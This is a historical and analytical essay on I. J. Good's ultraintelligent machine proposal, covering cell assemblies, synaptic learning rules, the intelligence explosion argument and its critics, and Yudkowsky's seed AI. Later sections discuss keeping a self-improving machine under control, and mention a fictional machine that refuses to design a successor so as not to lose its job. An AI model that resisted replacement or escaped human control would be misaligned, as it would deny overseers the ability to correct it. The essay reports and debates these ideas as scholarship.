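Good argued that storing meanings saves space, and he based the argument on regeneration. In communications engineering, this means replacing a noisy signal with the clean signal it most probably came from. It works if the possible signals are different enough, and the noise low enough, that the noisy versions of each signal form a separate clump. Listeners do something similar with speech. Each speaker pronounces a word slightly differently, but the listener usually remembers the word and forgets the exact sound, which leaves less to store and process.

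Choosing a single clean signal loses information and, if done too early, can cause mistakes. Suppose a listener hears "She ate the peach", and the first sound of the last word seems slightly more like "b" than "p", by 55 to 45. A listener who settled on "b" at once would hear "beach". But if the context makes "peach" 20 times as probable as "beach", combining the two kinds of evidence gives "peach" a probability of about 94 percent. Good thought a machine that made a definite choice at every stage could understand only people who spoke with "priggish accuracy". Probabilistic regeneration avoids early choices by keeping the probabilities of several possibilities, but it leaves more to process. Good expected a compromise between definite choices and probabilistic regeneration to work best for most purposes.

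An assembly in the network regenerates a thought when some of its subassemblies activate the whole assembly. The subassemblies carry the probabilities forward through their different degrees of activity. Good treated meaning as the last stage of this process. A listener goes from sounds to words and sentences, then to what the speaker meant, and can discard some detail at each stage.

To estimate the saving, Good imagined that every proposition has 100 possible wordings, each with an entirely separate representation in the brain. Storing one meaning instead of 100 wordings would cut storage by a factor of 100. The saving on associations is larger. To link the proposition that the bus leaves at noon with the proposition that lunch must end early, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links instead of one, because it would have to link each of 100 statements to each of 100 others.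 This saving matters for long-term recall because people usually need several other facts in mind to recall a fact.

Good admitted 100 was a pure guess. The assumption of separate representations also exaggerates the saving, because two wordings usually share words and so would share subassemblies, and nobody has to store wordings they have never met. The argument still gives a good reason for many wordings to have one common representation, but it does not show that this representation should consist of subassemblies. A canonical language would save just as much if somebody could design one.

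Good also had some evidence that meaning matters more for long-term memory than for immediate recall. Experiments had shown that people can repeat up to fifty words of nonsense about as well as meaningful text of the same length, if each word of the nonsense is likely to follow the five before it.

Modern translation networks develop something like a shared store of meanings during training. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) covers 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. When the network received single words, the concept accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in its internal vectors, and the language for 26 percent. The remaining 30 percent or so depended on the combination of concept and language, so meanings are only partly shared across languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (2025) describes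 earlier findings that multilingual models represent shared concepts mostly in their middle layers, and language-specific features in their early and late layers. This order resembles Good's sequence from words to meanings, but the findings do not show that the shared store develops because it saves space.

### From buses and ferries to vehicles

A machine that stores meanings should also be able to make new connections. Good's example was "ferry" and "fare". Someone who has never thought of these words together can still connect them in the same way as "bus" and "fare". A machine could make the same connection if it had grouped "bus" and "ferry" in one clump.

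In the network, the clump would consist of assemblies that share unusually many subassemblies. When the assembly for "bus" fires, it causes a little activity in closely associated assemblies, such as those for "ferry" and "train". These may pass a smaller amount on to their own associates. The whole clump becomes slightly active, although only one of its assemblies has fired. If this happens often, a new assembly is more likely to form to represent the clump. A word for the clump, such as "vehicle", encourages the process. Good thought people are not conscious of the weaker activity, so a new abstraction would feel to them like a flash of inspiration.

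Each member of a clump has to share subassemblies with many of the others, but they don't all have to share the same ones, just as different cows can have different sets of the usual properties. The network also has to find a clump that suits the inference. A private car is a vehicle but has no fare, so "public transport" would be a better basis than "vehicle" for linking "ferry" with "fare". Good's clumps could overlap, so "bus" could belong to both "vehicle" and "public transport", but he did not explain how the network would choose between them. He called making sure that abstraction would work one of the "most vital problems" of the design.

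### Learning meaning without a theory of it

Using a neural net mattered because a designer who used a canonical language would first have to solve all the problems of semantics. Good believed that a net could "in effect" learn semantics through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought that a child at first treats a word as one more property of an object, like its taste or smell, and learns the connection by implicit statistics. Knowing something about semantics would help the machine's instructor, but perhaps no more than it helps a child's teacher.

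He attached two conditions, that the designer choose the right parameters for the net and connect it properly to its senses and limbs. These conditions are hard to meet, because a child already has a brain that can learn language, and nobody knew which of the brain's features made this possible. Good offered the subassembly theory as "at least intuitive justification" for his belief. The theory makes the belief more plausible by describing how words could share structure with experiences and with one another. But he had no network that had learned even a few words, and he left the formation of abstractions as an open problem.

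Researchers have since shown that simulated assemblies can learn simple words. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, gave a network short sentences such as "the dog runs" while the assemblies for the sight of a dog and the act of running were active. The input did not indicate which word went with which assembly. After about ten sentences per word, the network formed a stable assembly for each noun in one area and for each verb in another. It could then go from a word to the matching sight or action and back. It later learned word order and produced new sentences.

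This supports Good's account of a child's first words, but Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou gave the network a lot of help. They supplied ready-made assemblies for the sounds, sights and actions, and made the visual area's connections to the area that would become the noun area especially strong. The network learned from words and scenes that occurred together, without reward or punishment. They also left out abstract words, so the experiment does not test how an assembly for "vehicle" would form.

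Large language models are stronger evidence that designers can do without a theory of meaning, although these models are not built from cell assemblies and learn mainly by predicting text. Some researchers deny that a model trained only on text can learn meaning. Liu and colleagues cite one such argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and intentions outside language. Good leaves out intentions and defines meaning only by how a statement changes what comes next. By that standard, a network can have meanings even if its designers cannot say what meaning is.

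## Learning, design and size

Good relied on the net to learn things that its designers could not explain to it, so he needed a rule for how its synapses change. He sketched one while discussing memory and restated it near the end of the essay. Under this rule, how a synapse changes depends only on its own strength and recent activity.

### A synapse with a few fixed strengths

Each artificial synapse has a limited set of strengths and moves between them one step at a time. It has a small probability of moving up a step when it helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small probability of moving down a step when it has been idle for a certain time. A strong synapse is less likely than a weak one to move up after use and more likely to move down after disuse.

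Good thought that limiting synapses to a fixed set of strengths made it easier to understand how memories can last. Such a synapse stays at one strength until it makes a whole step, whereas one that could take any value might drift with every small disturbance. He wanted the steps to happen by chance because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful. If a synapse had five strengths and moved up one at every use, it would go from the weakest to the strongest in four uses.

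A small probability of each synapse moving up is enough because an assembly has so many synapses. On Good's figures, the assembly for a word contains about 170 million neurons. If each neuron has a thousand synapses and a thirtieth of these come from other members of the assembly, about 5.6 billion synapses connect the members. If one in a thousand of these moved up when the assembly fired, 5.6 million would change.

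Good included the downward steps to avoid a problem Rosenblatt had noticed in a different theory. If neurons learned by permanently lowering their firing thresholds, all the thresholds might end up at the minimum. Good saw that synapses could all reach maximum strength in the same way, which he thought would be disastrous.

He gave no numbers, but a small example shows how the rule prevents this. In the example, a synapse has five possible strengths, from 0 to 4, and is either active or idle in each period. The last two columns give the long-run percentage of time it spends at each strength.

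| Strength | Chance of rising if active | Chance of falling if idle | Time at this strength if active in half of periods | Time at this strength if active in 80 percent of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | – | 6% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 25% | 41% |
| 4 | – | 4% | 6% | 41% |

The synapse that is active in 80 percent of periods spends as much time at strength 3 as at strength 4. At strength 3, its chance of rising in any period is 0.8 × 1 percent, or 0.8 percent. At strength 4, its chance of falling is 0.2 × 4 percent, which is also 0.8 percent. If every step had a 2 percent chance whatever the strength, the synapse would be four times as likely to rise from 3 as to fall from 4, and it would spend 75 percent of its time at its maximum strength.

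In this example the average strength is four times the proportion of periods in which the synapse is active, so the strength is a rough record of use. It is a poorer record if the synapse's chances of changing do not depend on its current strength. According to *Synaptic encoding of temporal contiguity*, such a synapse with enough strength levels can store little more than whether a probability is above or below some threshold.

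The example treats activity as independent of strength, but a stronger synapse is more likely to help its neuron fire, which gives it more opportunities to strengthen. Suppose activity rises evenly from 20 percent of periods at strength 0 to 80 percent at strength 4. With the chances in the table, the synapse spends about 17 percent of its time at the maximum. With a fixed 2 percent chance, it spends about 35 percent at the maximum and another 35 percent at zero. Good's adjustment for strength therefore cuts the time at the maximum by about half, even when use and strength reinforce each other.

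The rule also needs a suitable period of disuse. Good expected memories to last about a month with little loss. A month contains about five million half-seconds, so if an idle synapse had a one-in-five-million chance of dropping a step in each half-second, nearly two thirds of idle synapses would drop at least one step in a month. Good did not specify the period or the probability. In one passage he had idle synapses drift towards a standard strength, which would let very weak ones recover.

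Good concluded that even when a person recalls something often, some of the memory's synapses will step down in strength and its weaker subassemblies will detach from the rest. The memory then becomes simpler and more stereotyped, although what remains may be "deeply etched".

Later experiments found that strong synapses are harder to strengthen than weak ones, which supports one part of the rule. *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity* (van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett, 2012) describes these findings and reports a simulation of a neuron that had to recognise patterns it had met before. A synapse gained strength when its input was high and lost strength when it was low. The neuron stored about 18 percent more information when the losses were proportional to strength than when the changes had a fixed size and stopped at a limit. Larger changes made recent memories clearer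 but erased old ones sooner, which agrees with Good's reason for wanting small probabilities.

The evidence on fixed strengths is more mixed. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* cites experiments in which synapses seem to change in steps, and adds that synapses with only two strengths can resist chemical noise better than continuous ones. But according to *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes*, memory lifetime in the simplest models with discrete strengths grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. In these models, going from a billion synapses to Good's five trillion would make memories last only about 40 percent longer. Memories last longer if each one involves a small share of the neurons, as Good's assemblies do.

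### How a late reward could reach the right synapses

Good counted a synapse as "successfully used" if it contributed to activating or inhibiting a neuron, whether or not the machine then did the right thing. If a robot calls a cow a horse, the synapses behind the mistake are as likely to gain strength as those behind a correct answer. Yet Good expected the machine to learn from reward and punishment, so the rule for strengthening synapses needs an addition.

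Good assumed that the brain has pleasure centres whose function is reinforcement, and in his proposal for radio connections, positive reinforcement improved the tuning of the filters. But he did not explain how a pleasure centre would change a synapse's chance of moving up or down. The simplest repair would be a signal, sent through the whole net, that makes every recently active synapse more likely to move up.

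That could work when the reward comes at once. If it comes ten seconds late, about twenty assemblies have fired. Good estimates that each occupies a thirtieth of the cortex, so about half of all neurons have taken part in at least one. The signal would strengthen nineteen irrelevant thoughts along with the useful one. Over many repetitions the useful thought should gain most, because the others would vary, but learning this way would be slow. In an hour-long game of chess, a player has time for about 7,200 thoughts before learning the result.

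An earlier design had a similar weakness. In a 1948 report quoted in Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Turing described a machine that makes random choices and records them tentatively. Pain cancels all the tentative entries, and pleasure makes them permanent. This connects reward to learning directly, but a useless choice becomes permanent if it happens to come before a pleasure.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961. By then Arthur Samuel had partly solved it for draughts. As Barto explains, Samuel's program adjusted its score for a position to agree with the scores of positions it predicted would come later, so it could learn from a move before the game ended. Good cited the program in his essay, but as an example of adding up weighted clues.

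Richard Sutton, Barto's first doctoral student, developed the idea into temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. The system learns to predict its future reward and corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next. If a player's estimated chance of winning rises from 40 to 60 percent after a move, the rise can serve as an immediate reward. Good's machine would need a similar method to learn any task whose result comes much later.

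### Educating the machine

In 1950 Turing proposed building a childlike machine and educating it, and Good expected his own machine to be taught much like a child. A human teacher would provide some of the rewards and punishments, and the robot body would let the teacher see what the machine was doing and respond.

Good illustrated this kind of learning with an account of how a baby learns to speak. A newborn has a built-in tendency to exercise its voice. He assumed that its pleasure centres usually become active when it makes a sound that matches one it has recently heard, and that its parents also reward new sounds with attention. Assemblies form for the simplest speech sounds, then for syllables and short words, except words that bring punishment. The assembly for a word comes to share subassemblies with the assemblies for its sounds and for experiences such as the taste of milk.

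Matching sounds partly avoids the problem of late rewards, because the baby hears its own voice at once. But even if the machine learns by reward and punishment, its designer would have to build the pleasure centre and the mechanism that compares sounds, and so choose what the machine finds rewarding.

A teacher's time is also limited. At ten seconds each, the ten million statements that Good allowed for a lifetime's learning would take just over three years to say without a break. The machine would depend less on its teacher if it could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, as Good had suggested in his 1959 lecture. It could then sometimes learn without making any outward response. He compared this reward to a child's pleasure in understanding things, which he remembered feeling at the age of three.

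The machine would first have to recognise an improvement. Good noted that statisticians could already do this for points that fall into clusters. Suppose four experiences have the values 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the machine has put the first three in one group and the last in another. One measure of how bad a grouping is is the sum of the squared distances from each value to its group's average, which here is 38. Moving the 9 into the second group reduces the sum to 1, so the machine could reward itself for the change.

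But giving every experience its own group would reduce the sum to 0, and the machine would have learned nothing general. Good therefore also wanted a measure of simplicity. A hypothesis's simplicity and cogency, or persuasiveness, would give its initial probability, which the machine would then revise in the light of evidence. Nobody had an adequate measure of simplicity, and Good thought people rely on aesthetic pleasure instead. He thought the machine, too, should tend to reinforce circuits that correspond to simple hypotheses, even if its measure was far from ideal.

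Good also suggested how a network might favour simple ideas without calculating anything. A thought simple enough to be present all at once in a set of active circuits would be easier to consolidate than a more complicated one. Simple ideas would therefore be easier to remember whether or not they were true, so the machine would still need outside evidence.

Good wanted the machine to seek correct responses as well as understanding. He compared the choice to teaching people to swim, where one extreme school of instructors throws novices into the water and another may begin with lessons in hydrodynamics. He preferred a middle course that depended on the student. For a machine, the relative importance of understanding and correct responses would be another quantity for the designer to set.

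Good thought the hardest part of educating the machine came before its first word. In the essay, he called a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development, though not much more remarkable than what lower animals achieve. If so, "most of the struggle" would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. He noted in his lecture that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a human's, which fits this view. Language models have since learned to use words without first acquiring an ape's skill in the physical world, so the order he expected is not the only possible one.

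### A billion components or ten trillion

In discussing how much of the machine people would have to design, Good considered the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's view that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and possible states. Good was tempted to agree because of the subassembly theory, since subassemblies should appear naturally in almost any large, partly random network.

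Good thought that "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggested that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one might be equally good with 10¹³, or 10,000 times as many. He did not derive either number or define a component. If he meant neurons, the smaller machine would have a fifth as many as the human cortex, and the larger 2,000 times as many. At his price of ten dollars per neuron, they would cost $10 billion and $100 trillion, so only the smaller would be remotely affordable.

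The main argument for careless design is Good's 1959 claim that a large enough random network contains every network the machine could need. He added that "planning removes freedom", because an economical fixed design may exclude a network that later proves necessary. He also mentioned the biologist J. Z. Young's idea that young brains are more flexible because they contain more randomness, and that learning gradually uses up that randomness.

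But a random network may need to be impossibly large unless somebody plans its general layout. Suppose that a task needs a circuit of ten neurons with twenty particular connections. In a net of five billion neurons, each with a thousand synapses from neurons chosen anywhere in the net, the chance that one given neuron connects to another is one in five million. The expected number of copies of the circuit is

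(5 × 10⁹)¹⁰ × (2 × 10⁻⁷)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁷,

so the net almost certainly does not contain it. Now suppose that the net consists of blocks of 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron's synapses all come from its own block. The chance of a given connection is then one in ten, and the expected number of copies is about 5 × 10²⁵. The designer can leave individual connections to chance but has to decide how far they reach. Good's short-range radio links would have kept them local.

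Good also argued that people might avoid some of the design work by copying a brain's structure without understanding it. He mentioned John Griffith's idea of starting with animals that have very few neurons. If an artificial lobster needed only 20 neurons, its builders could perhaps add less important ones to make a lobster that learns.

Good pointed out that even if people knew all the relevant quantities in the human cortex, they would need theory to adapt them to a model with fewer components. For example, if three unrelated assemblies each occupy a thirtieth of the full-sized cortex, they have about 185,000 neurons in common. In a net a thousandth of the size, they would share only 185. To restore the original number, each assembly would have to occupy a third of the net, and a sequence of twenty would then use almost every neuron. Something else in the design would have to change, and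 designers could not work out what by copying the cortex alone.

Trial and error could replace some of this theory, but Good feared that the number of trials might be prohibitive. A designer who wanted to test five values for each of eight quantities, such as the firing threshold, the number of inhibitory synapses and the chance that a synapse moves up a step, would have 390,625 combinations to try, and would have to educate each net for some time to find out how well it learned. The designer would also have to make many choices before any really useful experiment. Good had made a similar point about the perceptron in 1959, when he supported Rosenblatt's attempt to prove theorems, despite the errors in them, because correct theorems would greatly reduce the need for simulation.

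Good wanted people to find the right quantities, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment to correct one another. He also thought people could do better than evolution, which he called wasteful and blind, because they can select intelligently.

### Good and "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) made a stronger case for size. He argued that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into machines, and that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly done better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can use the extra power.

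On this argument, the benefit of Good's factor of 10,000 is time. If the cost of a component halves every two years, a machine of 10¹³ components will cost the same after about 27 years as one of 10⁹ does at the start. A clever design would therefore give its owner the machine about 27 years earlier, a large gain for someone who wants it soon. Sutton also thought such cleverness can do lasting harm, because it often makes a system less able to use general methods.

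Sutton wanted designers to build in only methods that let a machine discover things for itself. Good would have agreed with him about what to leave out, because Good wanted a net that could learn the meanings of words without a programmer's theory of meaning. Sutton's website hosts a copy of Good's essay, although *The Bitter Lesson* does not mention it.

Good and Sutton differ more about the structure of the learner. Sutton warned that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Good took his assemblies, central control and attention span from a theory of how people think. He could reply that these features help the net to learn and contain no facts about cows or buses. Sutton accepted something similar in computer vision, noting that modern networks still have a few general principles built in. But Good proposed much more structure, with little evidence that all of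 it was necessary.

Good and Sutton are closer on education. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton complained that large language models mimic people instead of working out what to do, and argued for learning through reward. He thought that researchers who understood a squirrel's intelligence would be almost all the way to understanding a human's, and Good thought much the same of the ape. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning. Good's net would also keep learning, since his synaptic rule has no separate training stage.

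Good's view is therefore closer to Sutton's than to that of the programmers of his own day, but he thought there was a limit to what size could do. He gave the example of Hebb's original network, which had no inhibition and so would fill with activity however large it was. Good thought extra components could make up for a careless design, but only if someone first understood enough to make the network work at all.

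## How one machine leads to a better one

Good wanted people to use theory, money and experiment to reach the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected machines to design everything after that. His argument for this takes only a few lines of the essay. He cited three of his own earlier pieces for more on it, the oldest a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree.

### The argument in steps

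The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is Good's definition, and the second is hard to deny. But the third step is useful only if "better" means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why it should mean this. If people designed the first machine, it is the best machine that people can design, so a machine that designs better than people do can design something better than itself.

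Good's argument has a small gap, because his definition compares the machine with any one person, but a large group would probably design the first one. A machine could be a better designer than each engineer in the group and still be worse than all of them together. The definition narrows this gap by requiring the machine to "far surpass" any person, and the owners could also build and use several copies of the machine.

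The gap between the third and fourth steps is more serious. An explosion requires more than one better machine, so the process has to repeat, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's argument.

### The missing premise

The missing premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself.

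The obvious objection is that returns may diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, which leads to a 2.5 percent gain. The table compares the two cases, with the first machine's intelligence set at 1.

| Generations after the first machine | Every gain is 10 percent | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
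| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Good's premises are true in both cases, because every machine designs a better one. But in the second, intelligence never rises by more than about 21 percent in total. The percentages also require a scale of intelligence on which such gains make sense, and Good did not propose one.

Chalmers replied that returns are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. In a later paper, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the first paper. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

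In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gave two reasons why the Turing example is not enough. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. It also concerns the ability to design, which differs from intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

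Both criticisms are fair. Thorstad's own evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18. That evidence does not settle the question either, because companies kept the doubling going by putting far more labour and money into research, and in an intelligence explosion the improved machines would supply the extra labour. The outcome depends on whether each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires.

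*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrated this with a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction levels off if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Good's argument needs a number like *k* to stay above 1 for a long time, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

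Economists have begun to estimate a similar number for present-day AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers an explosion in which the computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Such an explosion requires two kinds of return on research to be greater than 1. The first concerns how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and the second how many research tasks it can do at all. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, but either could plausibly be below 1, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. It is therefore unclear whether the missing premise is true. Good also let his machines acquire new hardware, so he could still be right even if software improvements alone were not enough.

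Even a constant gain does not guarantee a fast explosion. Ord emphasises the generation time, the time one machine takes to produce the next. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, reaching 100 times the original intelligence takes 49 generations. That is less than a year at one week per generation, but 245 years at five years per generation. Good gave no generation time. His machine would have to build a successor and then educate it, which could take years unless the machines taught and learned much faster than people.

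### Whether the kind of machine matters

None of the four steps mentions neurons or programs. Chalmers said that his own version likewise does not require the machine to be a conventional computer, or even to compute. His later paper includes a parody, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences, that replaces the machine with a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

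The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would expect a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better teachers, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. This suggests that the form of the argument does not depend on the kind of machine, but that the missing premise may be true of only some kinds.

Chalmers expected that people could soon improve on a human-level machine if they had produced it by programming, machine learning or artificial evolution, because they could improve the program or the method. This reasoning does not apply to copying a brain, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

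Good's design partly copies the brain, but he did not want an exact copy. He had already suggested several ways the machine could surpass the brain, such as a somewhat longer attention span, more correction terms in recall, and a complete record of its experiences on film. Its designers could also change its learning rule. These would be improvements, but Good thought a longer attention span would stop being useful at some point, and he had no evidence that the other changes would lead to further gains of the same size.

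### What Good wrote about later machines

Good said little about how one machine would lead to a better one. In the introduction, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He expected people to build the first machine in their own image. His case for a neural net therefore applies only to the first machine, and its successors might have no neural nets.

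Good came closest to describing self-improvement when he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The improved machine would still be the same one, so no successor would take its job.

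"Equipment" here most likely means hardware. Elsewhere in the essay, Good used the word for a machine's physical parts, as when he rejected a design with a fibre for every pair of words because it would need too much equipment. A machine that added neurons or a faster computer would fit his description. Such a machine might also save time, because it could keep what it had learned instead of educating a successor from the beginning. But it would first have to make the new parts work with the old ones, and Good had warned that changing the size of a net requires theory.

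Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless, since people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

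Good did not explain what the extra money would buy. Twice as many neurons might not be enough, since he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The double-cost remark makes more sense alongside his view that most of the struggle would be to reach the intelligence of an ape. If the early stages are the hardest, the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence might be fairly cheap. The remark does not concern self-improvement, because people could build the more expensive machine themselves.

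Good also asked whether it would be ethical to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete, which implies that better machines would replace older ones. In his conclusions, he repeated that the first machine would lead to an intelligence explosion and said this would transform society in an unimaginable way, but he gave no further details.

No machine in the essay reads or rewrites its own program. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds a new system. Good's main argument is about the second kind. His remark about new equipment describes a machine that improves itself by adding parts rather than editing files.

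### The 1959 version

Good gave a shorter version of the argument at the end of his 1959 lecture. He argued that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", its owners can put it to work designing a better one, and an explosion will clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The $100,000,000 is a thousandth of what he later suggested for simulating a brain, a hundred billion dollars.

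This version does not define an ultraintelligent machine. It requires a machine that is good enough at design, even if it does not surpass people at everything else. That makes the starting point easier to reach, and Chalmers later noted that the process could in principle begin with a machine below the human level. Good did not explain in the lecture, either, why one improvement should lead to another as large, so both versions lack the same premise.

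In the lecture, Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would then be very short. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years to develop (20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5).

"Critical size" is also a term from nuclear physics for how large a lump of uranium must be to sustain a chain reaction. The comparison supports a sudden explosion, but it does not show that smaller machines would be useless, and that part of the claim now looks wrong. According to Tadepalli, AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, although it is uncertain whether the improvement can sustain itself.

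Because Good expected the transition to be short, he thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers. He believed this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This was one reason he valued ordinary programs, even though he expected the most capable machines to contain networks.

### Learning of type II

The lecture also covers another kind of improvement, "learning of type II", in which a system uses experience to improve how it learns.

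Suppose a machine predicts how long a journey will take. Its current prediction is 30 minutes, and today's journey takes 40. If it moves its prediction halfway towards the latest result, the new prediction is 35 minutes. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new prediction is 31. Changing the prediction is ordinary learning. If the machine finds after many journeys that moving a tenth of the way works better, and switches to that method, that is learning of type II. Improving the way it chooses the fraction would be learning of a still higher type.

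A machine that improves its way of learning comes fairly close to modifying itself. It may also make later improvements faster, so the gains could build on one another. Good also counted conscious thought and reasoning as a kind of experience, so a machine could in principle improve its methods by thinking about them. His definition is broad enough to include a program that rewrites the part of itself that learns.

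But a machine can do type II learning without rewriting anything. The machine in the example only changes a number that its designer left adjustable, and it needs no description of its own design. It also cannot replace its highest-level method unless it has a further method for doing so. If each higher type of learning belongs to a further layer of the cortex, as Good conjectured, the brain's structure would limit its number of levels of learning.

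Good did not connect learning of type II with the explosion. He introduced it while discussing the cortex, and when he reached the explosion several pages later, he described one machine designing another. Type II learning does not reappear in the 1965 essay, where the rule for strengthening and weakening synapses stays the same however much the machine learns. The idea is therefore better evidence that Good had thought about self-improvement than that he expected self-improvement to cause the explosion.

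### The docility condition

Good's best-known claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Later writers have often left out the condition. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quoted the famous paragraph but stopped just before the condition. Good also left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

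The condition that the machine be docile applies only to the claim about the last invention. A machine that is not docile could still start the explosion by designing better machines, but people would need at least one more invention, a way to control it. Good's solution is also partly circular, because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, and they could trust that advice only if the machine was already willing to help. Even then, the advice might not work on its successors, whose principles Good declined to guess.

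In the 1959 lecture, Good had given this job to the designers. He wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". That would avoid the circularity if the designers knew how to give machines this aim. In the kind of machine he later described, they would presumably have to do it by choosing what counts as a reward for the net, but he did not explain how rewards could produce such an aim or how the machine would pass it on.

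## Seed AI, and what its writers credited to Good

Good described the first ultraintelligent machine at length but said little about how it would improve itself. Yudkowsky proposed a program meant from the start for self-improvement. In September 1998, he announced a half-finished account of it, *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, to a mailing list. A new version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, followed in May 2000. In a notice for the Foresight Institute, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he defined seed AI by its ability to rewrite its own source code.

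*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out the theory of intelligence behind the design. On his website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". These texts are therefore evidence of what seed AI originally meant, but a poor guide to his later views.

### What the initial program contains

The 1998 account's table of contents already includes modules for particular domains, a world-model that integrates them, symbols and memory, goals, and "reflexive reasoning", which covers self-awareness and will.

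In 2002, Yudkowsky arranged the parts in five levels. The lowest is code, which plays the role of neurons in a brain. Above it are sensory modalities such as vision, then concepts, then thoughts, which combine concepts. The highest level is deliberation, which uses a series of thoughts to explain, predict or plan something. Each level depends on the ones below, so a symbol for "hamburger" alone gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers.

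Good's theory also runs from sensations through words to thoughts. He left recognition to the net because people cannot write down how they recognise things, whereas Yudkowsky thought programmers might write a sensory modality directly in code. Yudkowsky still expected the AI to learn a great deal for itself. He criticised projects that enter experts' beliefs by hand, and thought it would be unhealthy for programmers to have a permanent role in forming the AI's concepts.

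### Whether the program is compact

The word "seed" suggests a compact program that grows from almost nothing. *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, gives the same impression by describing the first version as having "a minimal intelligence".

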